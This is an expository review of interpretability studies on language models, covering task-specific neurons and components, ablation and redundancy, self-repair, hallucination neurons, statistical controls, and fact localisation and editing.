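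Counterfactual ablation may also make the neurons look more specific than they are, because it only changes what differs between the two prompts. A neuron that tracks whether a noun is plural has much the same value on "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", so swapping the two values could hardly affect addition. Zero ablation avoids this problem and still lowered accuracy in other domains by only 0.6 to 0.7 points. The finding that the neurons are specific is therefore better supported than the size of the effect, at least in the one model tested.

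Han and colleagues also asked this model how a rubber band left in a hot car differs from one kept at room temperature. When they set its language neurons to zero, the model got the physics right but made grammatical errors. It wrote grammatical sentences but reached wrong conclusions when they zeroed its physical reasoning neurons instead. They present this as a double dissociation, but the result rests on a single question, and they zeroed the top 5% of neurons, the level at which specificity was weakest.

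### GPT-2 and shared vocabulary

Tasks in the same domain share vocabulary. Physical tasks mention objects and materials, and social tasks mention people and feelings. Neurons that respond to these words could group the tasks by domain even if those neurons play no part in reasoning.

To test this, Han and colleagues repeated the overlap analysis on GPT-2 small, which can represent the words but can't do most of the tasks. It answered both prompts of a pair correctly 77% of the time in language but only 3% to 9% of the time in the other domains, where guessing would give 25%. It scored below chance there because it tended to prefer the same answer to both prompts. Its neuron lists still overlapped 2.7 times as much within domains as across them, but language accounted for most of that difference. Without the language tasks, the ratio was 1.6 and the difference was only marginally significant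 (p = 0.05).

They conclude that the grouping appears only when a model can do the tasks. But GPT-2 small is also nearly 200 times smaller than the smallest of the main models, and the top 0.1% of its neurons is only about 37 neurons, so overlap is a noisy measure. An early training checkpoint of one of the large models would be a better comparison.

As a second control, the researchers measured how similar the tasks' prompts were, using four methods that ranged from word counts to sentence embeddings. They grouped the tasks by each measure and compared the groups with the four domains, using a score that is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. Grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78, while grouping by the best measure of prompt similarity scored 0.39. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts could explain, although the remaining effect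 was much smaller with sentence embeddings than with the other three methods.

These controls cover the prompts but not the answers. The study scored neurons just before the answer, so some of them may only make one number a more likely output than another. Addition, number sequences and code that prints a number could all share such neurons without sharing a method of calculation.

### Heads and MLP blocks that every task shares

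Li and Subramani studied five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks. The tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object in the prompt, and two sets of school science questions (ARC Easy and ARC Challenge).

For each of a task's 1,000 examples, Li and Subramani listed the top 10% of components by integrated gradients or by RelP. They took the components that appeared on at least half of these lists as the task's set, then zeroed each set and measured accuracy on 200 new examples.

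Their specificity gap compares accuracy drops on the same task. For addition, it is the drop in addition accuracy from removing the units identified for addition, minus the average drop in addition accuracy from removing each of the other five tasks' sets. Because both drops are on the same task, differences in how fragile the tasks are can't produce a gap. Removing some sets may harm every task more. This raises the gap for the set's own task and lowers the gaps for the others, but the effects cancel out when the gaps are averaged across all six tasks.

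| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks, integrated gradients | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, integrated gradients | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's list in the task's set (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity (mean) | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap (mean, points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

The sets of heads and MLP blocks identified with integrated gradients were consistent and necessary but almost completely unspecific, since removing another task's set harmed a task nearly as much as removing its own. The gap was slightly larger with RelP, but removing the RelP sets did little more harm than removing random components, so little of the harm could have been specific to a task.

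The size of the sets explains much of this result. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and a typical set found by integrated gradients included 20 to 24 of them. Li and Subramani therefore removed most of the model's MLP blocks whichever task they started from, and doing that would ruin performance on almost any task. In Llama-3.2-3B, the average set for a task contained 17 to 28 of the 28 blocks.

Despite this result, smaller sets of heads may still be specific to one task. The five mathematics heads that Bair and colleagues found are only 0.5% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Li and Subramani themselves found that the set for addition was specific in most models when they listed the top 1% of components instead of the top 10%.

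Consistency is also weak evidence that a set of components explains how a model does a task. In OLMo-2-1B, the same components recurred most in the first 32 billion tokens of training, when the model was still close to guessing on most of the tasks. They recurred less as training went on.

### Neurons that are specific but rarely recur

Neurons show the reverse pattern. In Llama-3.2-3B, each example's list has about 23,000 neurons, of which only about 900 (3.9%) belong to the task's set. Yet removing that set harmed its own task far more than removing other tasks' sets did. The gap was even larger with mean ablation, at 36.1 points for integrated gradients and 30.7 for RelP, so setting neurons to zero doesn't explain it.

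Indirect object identification was an exception, since removing its recurring neurons left accuracy on the task unchanged. Li and Subramani found a likely reason when they repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders. Removing the 256 features that recurred across examples did not lower accuracy, but removing each example's own top features made the correct name at least 160,000 times less probable. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that identify the correct name differ from example to example.

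Boolean logic also showed little effect, but some of the models were close to guessing on it, so they had little accuracy to lose.

Features, like neurons, were inconsistent across a task's examples. On average, 17.3% of an example's features belonged to the task's set, compared with 9.4% of its neurons in the same model. The features were about as specific as the neurons, and the feature sets were about a tenth the size of the neuron sets.

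### One task, two attribution methods

The attribution method can affect which components are selected more than the task does. When integrated gradients and RelP each selected a set of heads and MLP blocks for the same task, the two sets had an average Jaccard index of 0.23. The sets that integrated gradients selected for two different tasks had an average index of 0.56.

A method's bias toward one type of component may explain part of this. In the two Gemma models, 93.5% and 98.5% of the components in the integrated gradients sets were MLP blocks, while the RelP sets contained many more attention heads. Two tasks may therefore seem to share a circuit because the method tends to select the same components for any task.

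The problem is less severe for neurons. The two methods again agreed poorly on the same task, with an index of 0.16, but the sets for different tasks usually overlapped even less. Both methods also gave large specificity gaps, so this result does not depend on which method identifies the right neurons.

### Reconciling the two studies

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in the size of the units tested. Han and colleagues tested only neurons, and Li and Subramani also found that neurons were task-specific. An MLP block in Llama-3.2-3B contains 8,192 neurons, so two tasks can use entirely different neurons and still share every block.

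The thresholds are closer than they look because Li and Subramani start with the top 10% of neurons for each example, and most of these do not recur across examples. In Llama-3.2-3B, the final sets range from about 200 neurons for ARC Challenge to about 6,800 for the colour question, or 0.1% to 3% of the model's neurons. Both studies found that specificity weakened as the sets grew. When Li and Subramani started with the top 30% instead, the gap for neurons fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points with integrated gradients and from 26.8 to 14.8 with RelP.

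The studies also differ in scope. Han and colleagues ask whether tasks in a domain share neurons, while Li and Subramani ask whether each task has its own. Addition and Boolean logic would both count as formal reasoning, so they should share neurons if the model's neurons are organised by domain. But Li and Subramani found little overlap between any two neuron sets except those for the two ARC tests, which come from the same benchmark.

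Finally, Han and colleagues add up a neuron's scores over all examples, which can hide differences between them. The scores below are invented.

| Neuron | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Neurons A and B have the highest totals, although each matters for only one example. Counting how often a neuron is among an example's top two would rank C first. So a pooled list can look like a stable set even when the model uses different neurons on each example. But the lists in Han and colleagues' study can't consist only of neurons like A and B, because replacing the listed neurons also harmed performance on tasks that weren't used to select them.

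It remains unclear whether a large model uses a stable set of neurons for a task. Han and colleagues did not measure how often the same neurons recur from one example to the next. Li and Subramani tested no model above 4 billion parameters, but suggest that larger models may have enough capacity for circuits that are both stable and distinct.

The effects of zero ablation also differ in size. Li and Subramani's neurons had a necessity of about 0.5, while zeroing Han and colleagues' neurons lowered accuracy by less than 9 points in every domain. One reason is that Han and colleagues left out each set's own task. Their models also only had to rank the right answer above one alternative, whereas Li and Subramani's had to rank the right token above every other token in the vocabulary. Some of Li and Subramani's sets were also larger.

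### Running one task with another task's circuit

Hanna and colleagues kept one task's circuit intact, corrupted the rest of the model and tested whether the circuit was sufficient for a different task. Damaging the circuit would instead test whether it was necessary for that task.

One study compared five formal language tasks, which test grammar, word forms or word meaning, with five functional ones, which also require reasoning, knowledge or keeping track of a situation. In five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, it looked for each task's smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks that preserved at least 85% of performance. On average, the circuits ranged from 0.7% of the model's connections, for subject–verb agreement, to 3.0%, for naming an object's colour.

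| Tasks compared | Median Jaccard index | Median faithfulness on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

The circuits for formal tasks overlapped only slightly more with each other than with those for functional tasks. If a model had one language network for all formal tasks, the difference should be much larger. The faithfulness scores separate the two groups better, and when Hanna and colleagues clustered the tasks by these scores, the formal tasks formed a separate group. But a score of 0.11 means the circuit recovers only 11% of the model's performance. A typical circuit fails at almost every other task, though less completely at tasks in its own group.

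The separation was clearer in circuits built from whole components, or from single coordinates of the components' outputs, which the paper calls neurons. The grouping therefore does not depend on one choice of unit, which adds some weight to the result.

Every circuit contained every MLP block, a shared part that Hanna and colleagues call an MLP backbone. Excluding this shared part at least halved the circuits' size but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10. Hanna and colleagues also considered whether functional tasks overlap with formal ones only because they are written in words. Tasks without sentences, such as "25 + 3 =" and repeating a random token, still overlapped with the formal tasks by 0.09 on average, so reading sentences explains little of the overlap.

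These results fit Li and Subramani's findings about heads and MLP blocks, but they conflict with Han and colleagues' finding that the units for language tasks overlap more with each other (a Jaccard index of 9.9%) than with those for other tasks (1.0%). The near-duplicate agreement tasks may explain some of the conflict, and the studies also used different units and models. Han and colleagues took two of their tasks from Hanna and colleagues, so applying both methods to the same tasks and models would be fairly easy.

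### When separate tasks use the same units

Even if two tasks depend on exactly the same units, they may not share a mechanism. Suppose that task A depends on the sum of two hidden units, x + y, and task B on their difference, x − y. Zeroing either unit harms both tasks. But subtracting the average of x and y from each unit makes the sum zero and leaves the difference unchanged, so it harms only task A.

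*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports that syntax and meaning depended on different subspaces in language models, although the same units took part in both. A subspace here is a set of directions, each of which can combine the activations of several units. Failing to find a double dissociation between units is therefore weak evidence against separate mechanisms.

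### Which weights produce which failures

Accuracy measures how often a damaged model is wrong but not what kinds of errors it makes, so Roll and colleagues scored damaged models with a checklist based on tests for aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. They zeroed between 25% and 100% of the weights in one matrix of one layer at a time in five models with about 1 billion parameters.

The researchers tested seven matrices. In the attention heads, the query and key matrices determine how much attention each token receives, while the value and output matrices determine what information the head moves. In the MLP block, the gate and up matrices compute the neurons' activations, and the down matrix projects those activations back to the model's hidden dimension. A language model then checked 112,426 responses for 21 symptoms, such as unclear meaning, missing function words and endless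 repetition.

At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of responses after damage to MLP matrices and in 56.8% after damage to attention matrices. MLP damage led to more vague, formulaic and off-topic text. Attention damage had relatively more effect on fluency and word form, causing problems such as false starts and garbled words.

This crossed pattern resembles a double dissociation, but a very weak one, because neither kind of damage spared any group of symptoms. The largest differences for individual symptoms were only about 2 percentage points. Roll and colleagues still found a difference when they compared lesions that caused similar numbers of symptoms, so the greater severity of MLP damage doesn't fully explain it. They also found the difference with another language model as the judge, although the details for individual symptoms changed.

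Problems with grammar and meaning were most common after damage to early layers, while problems with fluency and word form peaked when the damage was about 60% of the way through the model. Damage to layers beyond about 70% of the way through had almost no effect on the symptoms.

The damaged models did not closely resemble people with aphasia. Repetition appeared in 43.4% of the models' responses and 10.9% of the human ones, while difficulty finding words appeared in 0.3% of the models' responses and 22.2% of the human ones. The models always output the most probable next token, which encourages repetition and may explain part of the difference in how often it appeared. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), which used a classifier to guide the damage, reports more success in isolating circuits for particular language functions, but also reports that the types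 of impairment were highly entangled.

In a model with 7 billion parameters, damage to a single layer produced no detectable symptoms. The difference between MLP and attention matrices reappeared only when Roll and colleagues damaged several layers at once. Zeroing a quarter of the gate weights then caused repetition in 41% of responses, while the same damage to the key weights caused it in 2%.

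## Redundancy: backup components and interchangeable neurons

Roll and colleagues detected no symptoms when they damaged a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, but they detected many when they damaged several layers at once. A small effect from removing one component can mean that the model doesn't use it for the task, or that other components can do the same work. Large effects are ambiguous too, because removing a different set of neurons may also harm the task.

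### When either component is enough, and when the model needs both

Three hypothetical models each score 100% on a task with components A and B intact and 0% with both removed, but their scores differ when only one is removed.

| Components left | Model 1: either is enough | Model 2: both are necessary | Model 3: each adds half |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only A | 100% | 0% | 50% |
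| Only B | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In model 1, removing either component alone does not lower the score, so a researcher who tests one component at a time would conclude that the task depends on neither. In model 2, removing either one lowers the score by all 100 points, so a researcher who tests only A might wrongly locate the whole task there. The two separate losses in model 2 add up to 200 points, twice the largest possible loss. Separate effects add up to the joint effect only in model 3.

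The size of the departure from additivity is

I = v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅)

where v is the accuracy with the listed components in place. I is −100 points in model 1, +100 in model 2 and 0 in model 3. Calculating it requires removing both components together as well as each one separately.

Some researchers instead give each component a single score, its Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, the study of how to divide a team's earnings among its members. The score is how much adding the component raises performance, averaged over every possible order of adding the components.

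| Order | Model 1: A adds | Model 1: B adds | Model 2: A adds | Model 2: B adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B, then A | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

For n components, the Shapley value of component i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of components that excludes i, and |S| is the number of components in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings in which the components before i are exactly those in S.

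Unlike the effects of removing components one at a time, the averaged values always add up to the total, and they give some credit to a component that has a backup. But A and B each get half in all three models, so the values don't show whether the task needs both components or only one. In model 1, one component can be dropped to make the model smaller without losing the ability, which is destroyed only if both are removed. Removing either component in model 2 destroys the ability, so neither can be dropped.

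The four critical units that Qin and colleagues found in small Llama models resemble model 1, since any one of them was enough to prevent collapse. Bair and colleagues' sparse regression over heads would probably miss such a group, because any given pair of heads had about a 4% chance of being switched off together in any of their 100 evaluations.

### Layers as players in a game

A model with 32 layers has about 4.3 billion possible sets of layers, too many to calculate exact Shapley values. In *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) estimate the values instead. They remove random sets of layers, measure perplexity on sample text, and train a small network to predict that perplexity from the list of layers kept. The small network needs very little compute to evaluate a new set, so it is practical to average each layer's contribution over many sets.

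They give an example from book text of why testing layers separately can mislead.

| Layers removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 27 | 14.98 |
| 10 | 14.99 |
| 11 | 15.02 |
| 27 and 10 | 15.45 |
| 10 and 11 | 15.43 |

Layers 27 and 10 are the least harmful to remove individually, but removing 10 and 11 together does less harm than removing 27 and 10. Retesting the remaining layers after the first removal doesn't find the better pair, because that procedure has already removed layer 27. The best pair to remove is therefore not always the two layers that are least harmful to remove individually, but the difference in this example is under 0.2%, too small to show that this matters much in practice.

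How the layers are chosen can matter more when many are removed. With nine layers removed from Llama-3-8B, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 45 using estimated Shapley values, 64 using SLEB, which removes layers one at a time, and about 2,550 using Block Influence. With 12 layers removed, SLEB did better than the Shapley values on Wikipedia text (127 against 305) but worse on two other collections. Ding and colleagues still rank layers by a single average for each, so their method could remove both layers in a pair that back each other up.

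### The Hydra effect

In model 1, A and B could both be active all the time, or B could become active only when A is missing. Self-repair means changes in later components that make up for an ablated one. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual-knowledge prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

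They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

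To find out why, McGrath and colleagues replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured the direct effects of all later layers again. They saw two kinds of response. In one example, when they ablated the attention heads in layer 18, those in layer 20 contributed more to the answer. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. The other response came from late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the model's preferred answer but lowered it less after the ablation.

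Later components can offset part of an ablation's effect without acting as backups. Suppose an attention layer adds 5 to the logit of "baseball" and a late MLP block responds by subtracting 2, leaving a net gain of 3. If an experimenter removes the attention layer and the MLP block then subtracts nothing, the logit falls by 3 instead of 5. The ablation therefore understates the layer's direct contribution by 40%.

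In the middle layers, where the two responses were strongest, they together restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer that directly adds 5 to the logit would therefore appear to add only about 1.5 when ablated. Later attention layers did more of the compensating when an early layer was ablated, but when layer 23 of 32 was ablated, almost all of it came from the MLP blocks.

McGrath and colleagues did not remove an attention layer together with its apparent backup, which they say would be necessary to learn whether the backup supplies the same information to later layers or only pushes the output towards the same answer. Their method also gives little evidence about how the model compensates for removing the earliest layers, which have large total effects but almost no direct effect.

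It is unclear why a model would learn to compensate for damage that doesn't occur in normal use. In 2022, Wang and colleagues found "backup heads" for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. DeepMind's model also compensates for damage but was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself sometimes breaks components, which would make spare components useful.

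### Repair of single heads, and repair by rescaling

Removing a whole attention layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow test. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore removed single heads from several families of models on general text. They define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Later parts of the model have made up 60% of the loss.

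On the 2% of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect, many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. Because of this variation, a fixed correction, such as multiplying every measured effect by three, could not recover a head's true contribution on a particular prompt.

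Some of the repair involved no attention head or MLP block at all. Removing a head usually makes the final residual stream shorter. The normalisation step then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it,

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5, or −0.31, instead of the −0.5 expected without rescaling. The 2% rescaling therefore appears to repair 0.19 of the 0.5, or 38%. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair in real models.

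Rescaling helps the model less than these figures suggest, because it also enlarges the logits of wrong answers. Suppose the closest wrong answer in the example has a logit of 8, and the head contributes nothing to it. The correct answer's lead was 2 before the ablation. Ablating the head reduces the lead to 1.5 without rescaling and 1.53 with it, so rescaling restores only 6% of the lost logit difference.

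The choice of replacement affects this kind of repair too. When Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one head in a small model with its output from other text, the divisor shrank on 91% of the tested tokens. It shrank on 99% when they used the head's mean output and on 100% when they used zero.

They also traced the changes in late MLP blocks to a few neurons in each case, but the neurons differed from prompt to prompt. So an experimenter could not prevent self-repair by removing a fixed set of neurons beforehand.

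### Layers that undo part of the previous layer

Components also counteract earlier ones in undamaged models and outside the late MLP blocks. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, each layer's vector tended to point partly against the previous one, with an average cosine of about −0.2 and values reaching −0.4 in some pairs. Two random vectors of the same dimension as Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream would usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero.

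The pattern was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers and involved only immediate neighbours. Models acquire it during training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through and visible by 21%. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models lacked it, so ablation results from GPT-2 may not apply to newer models.

To test whether a layer responds to the one before it, Patrawala and colleagues multiplied the preceding layer's output by factors between 0 and 2. The larger the output, the more strongly the next layer opposed it. The main directions in the preceding layer's output fell into two groups. The next layer cancelled one group almost completely and strengthened the other by about half.

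Suppose a layer writes the vector (1, 1), and the next layer increases the first coordinate by half and cancels the second. Later layers receive (1.5, 0). Removing the first layer therefore subtracts (1.5, 0) from their input, not (1, 1), and what it wrote in the second coordinate has no effect on them. The first layer's output alone is a poor guide to the effect of removing it.

When Patrawala and colleagues removed a layer's output entirely, the next layer's vector turned to point partly in the direction of the missing one, mostly in early layers. Loss of cancellation alone would not cause this, so it looks more like a genuine backup. They caution that this state never occurs in normal use and that the compensation may have a different cause from the corrections that normally occur. They measured the directions of vectors, not task performance, so the experiment doesn't measure how much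 accuracy the compensation preserves.

### Facts spread over many neurons

A model can also keep giving the same answer after losing a neuron without any self-repair, because many neurons raise the logit of that answer. Suppose ten neurons each add 0.5 to the logit of "John", which leads the next most likely token by 3. Removing one neuron reduces the lead to 2.5, so the answer stays the same. Each further removal reduces the lead by another 0.5, but accuracy doesn't drop until the seventh neuron is removed.

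Many neurons usually have to change before a model gets a fact wrong. Shone and Dunlap found in November 2026 that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. They describe several paths by which a model recalls a fact. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" whether the prompt is about the author of the fourth Gospel or a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. An automatic description of when this neuron activates does not mention John, so a search based only on its inputs could overlook it.

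Even if ablating any single neuron has little effect on a model's recall of a fact, the neurons that contribute to it may still be easy to identify from what they add to the output. But these neurons may not be specific to that fact. Removing the "John" neuron to make the model forget who wrote the Gospel would also remove support for the name of the password cracker John the Ripper.

### Neurons for hallucination

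If many neurons carry similar information, a small set that works may not be the only one that would. In 2025, Gao and colleagues reported that they could predict when a model would hallucinate, or make up an answer, from a tiny share of its neurons, which they called H-neurons. They also reported that changing these neurons' activations changed the model's behaviour. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in Google's Gemma 3 4B and its medical counterpart, MedGemma 4B.

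They had each model answer every question ten times and kept only the questions where all ten answers were right or all ten were wrong. For each answer, they measured how much each of the model's 348,160 neurons contributed to its layer's output. They then trained a classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones, with a penalty that sets most neurons' weights to zero. The H-neurons are those with nonzero weights.

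The classifier again detected hallucinations. The scores below are for Gemma. Each is the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be a hallucination than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Questions | H-neurons | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 9 | 0.81 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 8 | 0.97 |
| NQ-Open (web searches) | 4 | 0.63 |

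Leaving out the questions with mixed answers makes detection easier, so these scores might be lower on ordinary questions.

Cavus and colleagues then set the H-neurons' activations to zero or doubled them, and measured how often the models answered correctly.

| Model and questions | Intact | H-neurons zeroed | H-neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
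| MedGemma, BioASQ | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Zeroing nine H-neurons lowered Gemma's score by 2.4 points, a small but statistically significant drop (p < 0.001). Zeroing random neurons from the same layers lowered it by 1.4 points, so only 1.0 point of the drop is specific to the H-neurons. Necessity by Li and Subramani's formula is 0.02. The significance test compared the zeroed model with the intact one, not with the random control, so the evidence that these neurons matter more than others is fairly weak.

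Switching the neurons off also made the answers less accurate, when it should have made them more accurate if the neurons caused hallucinations. The models may have refused more often, which the scoring counts as wrong, or they may have suffered general damage. Cavus and colleagues did not test the models on other tasks, which they call the most important experiment to do next.

### Five diagnostics

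The paper proposes five checks for any claim that a behaviour depends on a short list of neurons. Overlap in the table is measured by the Jaccard index, except in the third row, which gives the share of the original list that reappears.

| Check | Warning sign | Result for Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with neurons outside the list | More than about 30% of the list has a partner with a correlation above 0.7 | 19 of 22 neurons |
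| Repeating the search on resampled data | Average overlap below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
| Repeating the search with a penalty that spreads weight | Less than 50% overlap | 0% to 25% |
| Ablating random neurons from the same layers | Similar effect | 1.4 points lost, against 2.4 |
| Repeating the search on other datasets and models | Average overlap near zero | 0 to 0.29 between datasets |

The 22 neurons come from three searches, one for each set of questions. For TriviaQA, the correlation and overlap checks used a second run of the search, which selected ten neurons instead of nine. An overlap of 0.47 for those ten means that two resampled lists typically share about six neurons.

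The first three checks concern the penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation and the classifier needs a total weight of 1.

| Weights | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The original penalty is the same in every row. When two neurons are nearly identical, small accidents of the data decide which one the search keeps. A penalty on the sum of squares instead favours sharing the weight equally, so ten such neurons would get only 0.1 each and might fall off the list. Groups of similar neurons should therefore produce low overlap between the lists from the two penalties, and the third check adds only a little to the first.

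The correlation check compares each selected neuron with almost 350,000 others, so many ordinary neurons might also have a partner with a correlation above 0.7. The paper gives no figure for randomly chosen neurons. The resampling result doesn't have this problem and is better evidence that the lists are not unique.

In the fifth check, the TriviaQA and BioASQ lists shared four neurons, far more than chance would give, but no neuron was on all three lists. The TriviaQA classifier still scored 0.87 when Cavus and colleagues applied it unchanged to BioASQ, so much of the signal must be available from more than one set of neurons. Three neurons on Gemma's TriviaQA list were also on MedGemma's BioASQ list. One of them, in layer 16, was also on Gemma's own BioASQ list, which makes it a good candidate for testing on its own.

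These results show that many neurons are interchangeable for detecting hallucinations, but they don't establish whether those neurons play the same role in causing them. Two neurons with the same activations can add different vectors to the residual stream, in which case ablating them would have different effects. Cavus and colleagues suggest a stronger version of the fourth check that would help settle this, using control neurons that correlate strongly with the selected ones. If ablating the controls did as much harm, the selected neurons would be no better candidates for the location than the controls.

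### Random networks as a control

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed the test by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem, and demonstrates it with a BERT model whose weights are random.

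The experiment ran 300 film-review sentences through this untrained model and tested whether its activations correlated with the review's sentiment. Several combinations of a layer and a direction in the activations passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05, but 1,000 tests on pure noise would produce about 50 such results, and a standard correction for multiple tests would remove them. A simple classifier trained on the activations also predicted the sentiment better than chance. Multiple testing would not account for this result, because even a random network's activations depend on the words it reads, and words like "terrible" reveal the sentiment. The activations therefore contain information about sentiment that the network has never learned to use.

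The paper distinguishes two reasons why an explanation may not be unique. In underspecification, several explanations fit the observations equally well, as when different short lists of neurons all predict hallucinations. Restricting which explanations are allowed can help. In overdetermination, the network itself contains several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the behaviour, as in model 1. Overdetermination calls for more varied interventions, and preferring the smallest explanation doesn't help, since A alone and B alone are equally small and both sufficient. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, not just the one the method returned.

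It also recommends comparing each finding with what the same method produces when the proposed mechanism is absent. The comparisons answer different questions.

| Comparison | What a similar result would suggest |
|---|---|
| Same architecture with random weights | The finding doesn't depend on training |
| One block with its weights reset | The finding doesn't depend on what that block learned |
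| Random rotation of the activations | Individual units are not special |
| Shuffled labels | The method finds patterns where there are none |
| Partly trained checkpoint | The finding may appear before the ability does |

These tests can take little compute. Twenty random versions are enough for a p-value below 0.05 if the real network beats all of them, since the p-value is then 1/21, or 0.048. Several of the comparisons need at most one run of the model per version.

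Some published studies already include a version of these tests. For example, Kryvosheieva and colleagues shuffled grammaticality labels, and Li and Subramani used early training checkpoints. Cavus and colleagues did not test a random network, but they could run the same answers through a copy of Gemma with random weights and measure how well a few of its neurons detect hallucinations.

A network with random weights is less useful as a control for ablation because it can't do the task, so removing parts of it can't lower its accuracy. It is more informative to ablate matched random components of the trained model, and to ablate components in pairs or groups to reveal backups.

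## Editing or retraining the located parts

Researchers can also test localisation by changing components rather than removing them. They edit the components' weights or train them further so that a model states a different fact, does better at mathematics or stops answering dangerous questions. If a task depends on a particular set of components, changing that set should affect the model's behaviour on the task more, or with fewer side effects, than changing another set of the same size. Without that comparison, a successful edit is weak evidence that the task depends on the edited components.

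### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Early studies of this kind looked at single facts. In 2022, Dai and colleagues used integrated gradients to identify what they called knowledge neurons, each tied to a fact such as the capital of France. Raising these neurons' activations made the model express the corresponding fact more strongly, and lowering them had the opposite effect.

The same year, Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, which restores parts of a damaged run to see which of them bring the answer back. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, describe the procedure:

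1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its internal values. In their example, "Seattle" has a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. Run the noised prompt again, but restore the original outputs of a few neighbouring MLP blocks at one token.
4. Measure how much of the lost probability returns.

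The tracing effect is

(p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised)

If restoring some blocks raised the probability to 0.4, the effect would be 0.399 / 0.922, or 0.43.

Averaged over many facts, the effects were largest in fairly early layers, so Meng and colleagues edited there. Their method, ROME, changes the down-projection of one MLP block so that the block produces a different output for the chosen subject. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, ROME edits layer 6 by default. The edits worked well, and this seemed to be because tracing had found where the model stores its facts.

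### Where tracing points and where edits succeed

Average tracing effects can hide differences between facts, whose effects peak at different layers. Hase and colleagues therefore compared tracing and editing one fact at a time, using 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For many of these facts, tracing effects peaked in layers such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and a related method usually edit.

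They used ROME to replace each true answer with a false one, for example making the model say that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. They repeated this at nine different layers and scored each edit by

(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raises "Sweden" from 1% to 90% scores 0.90.

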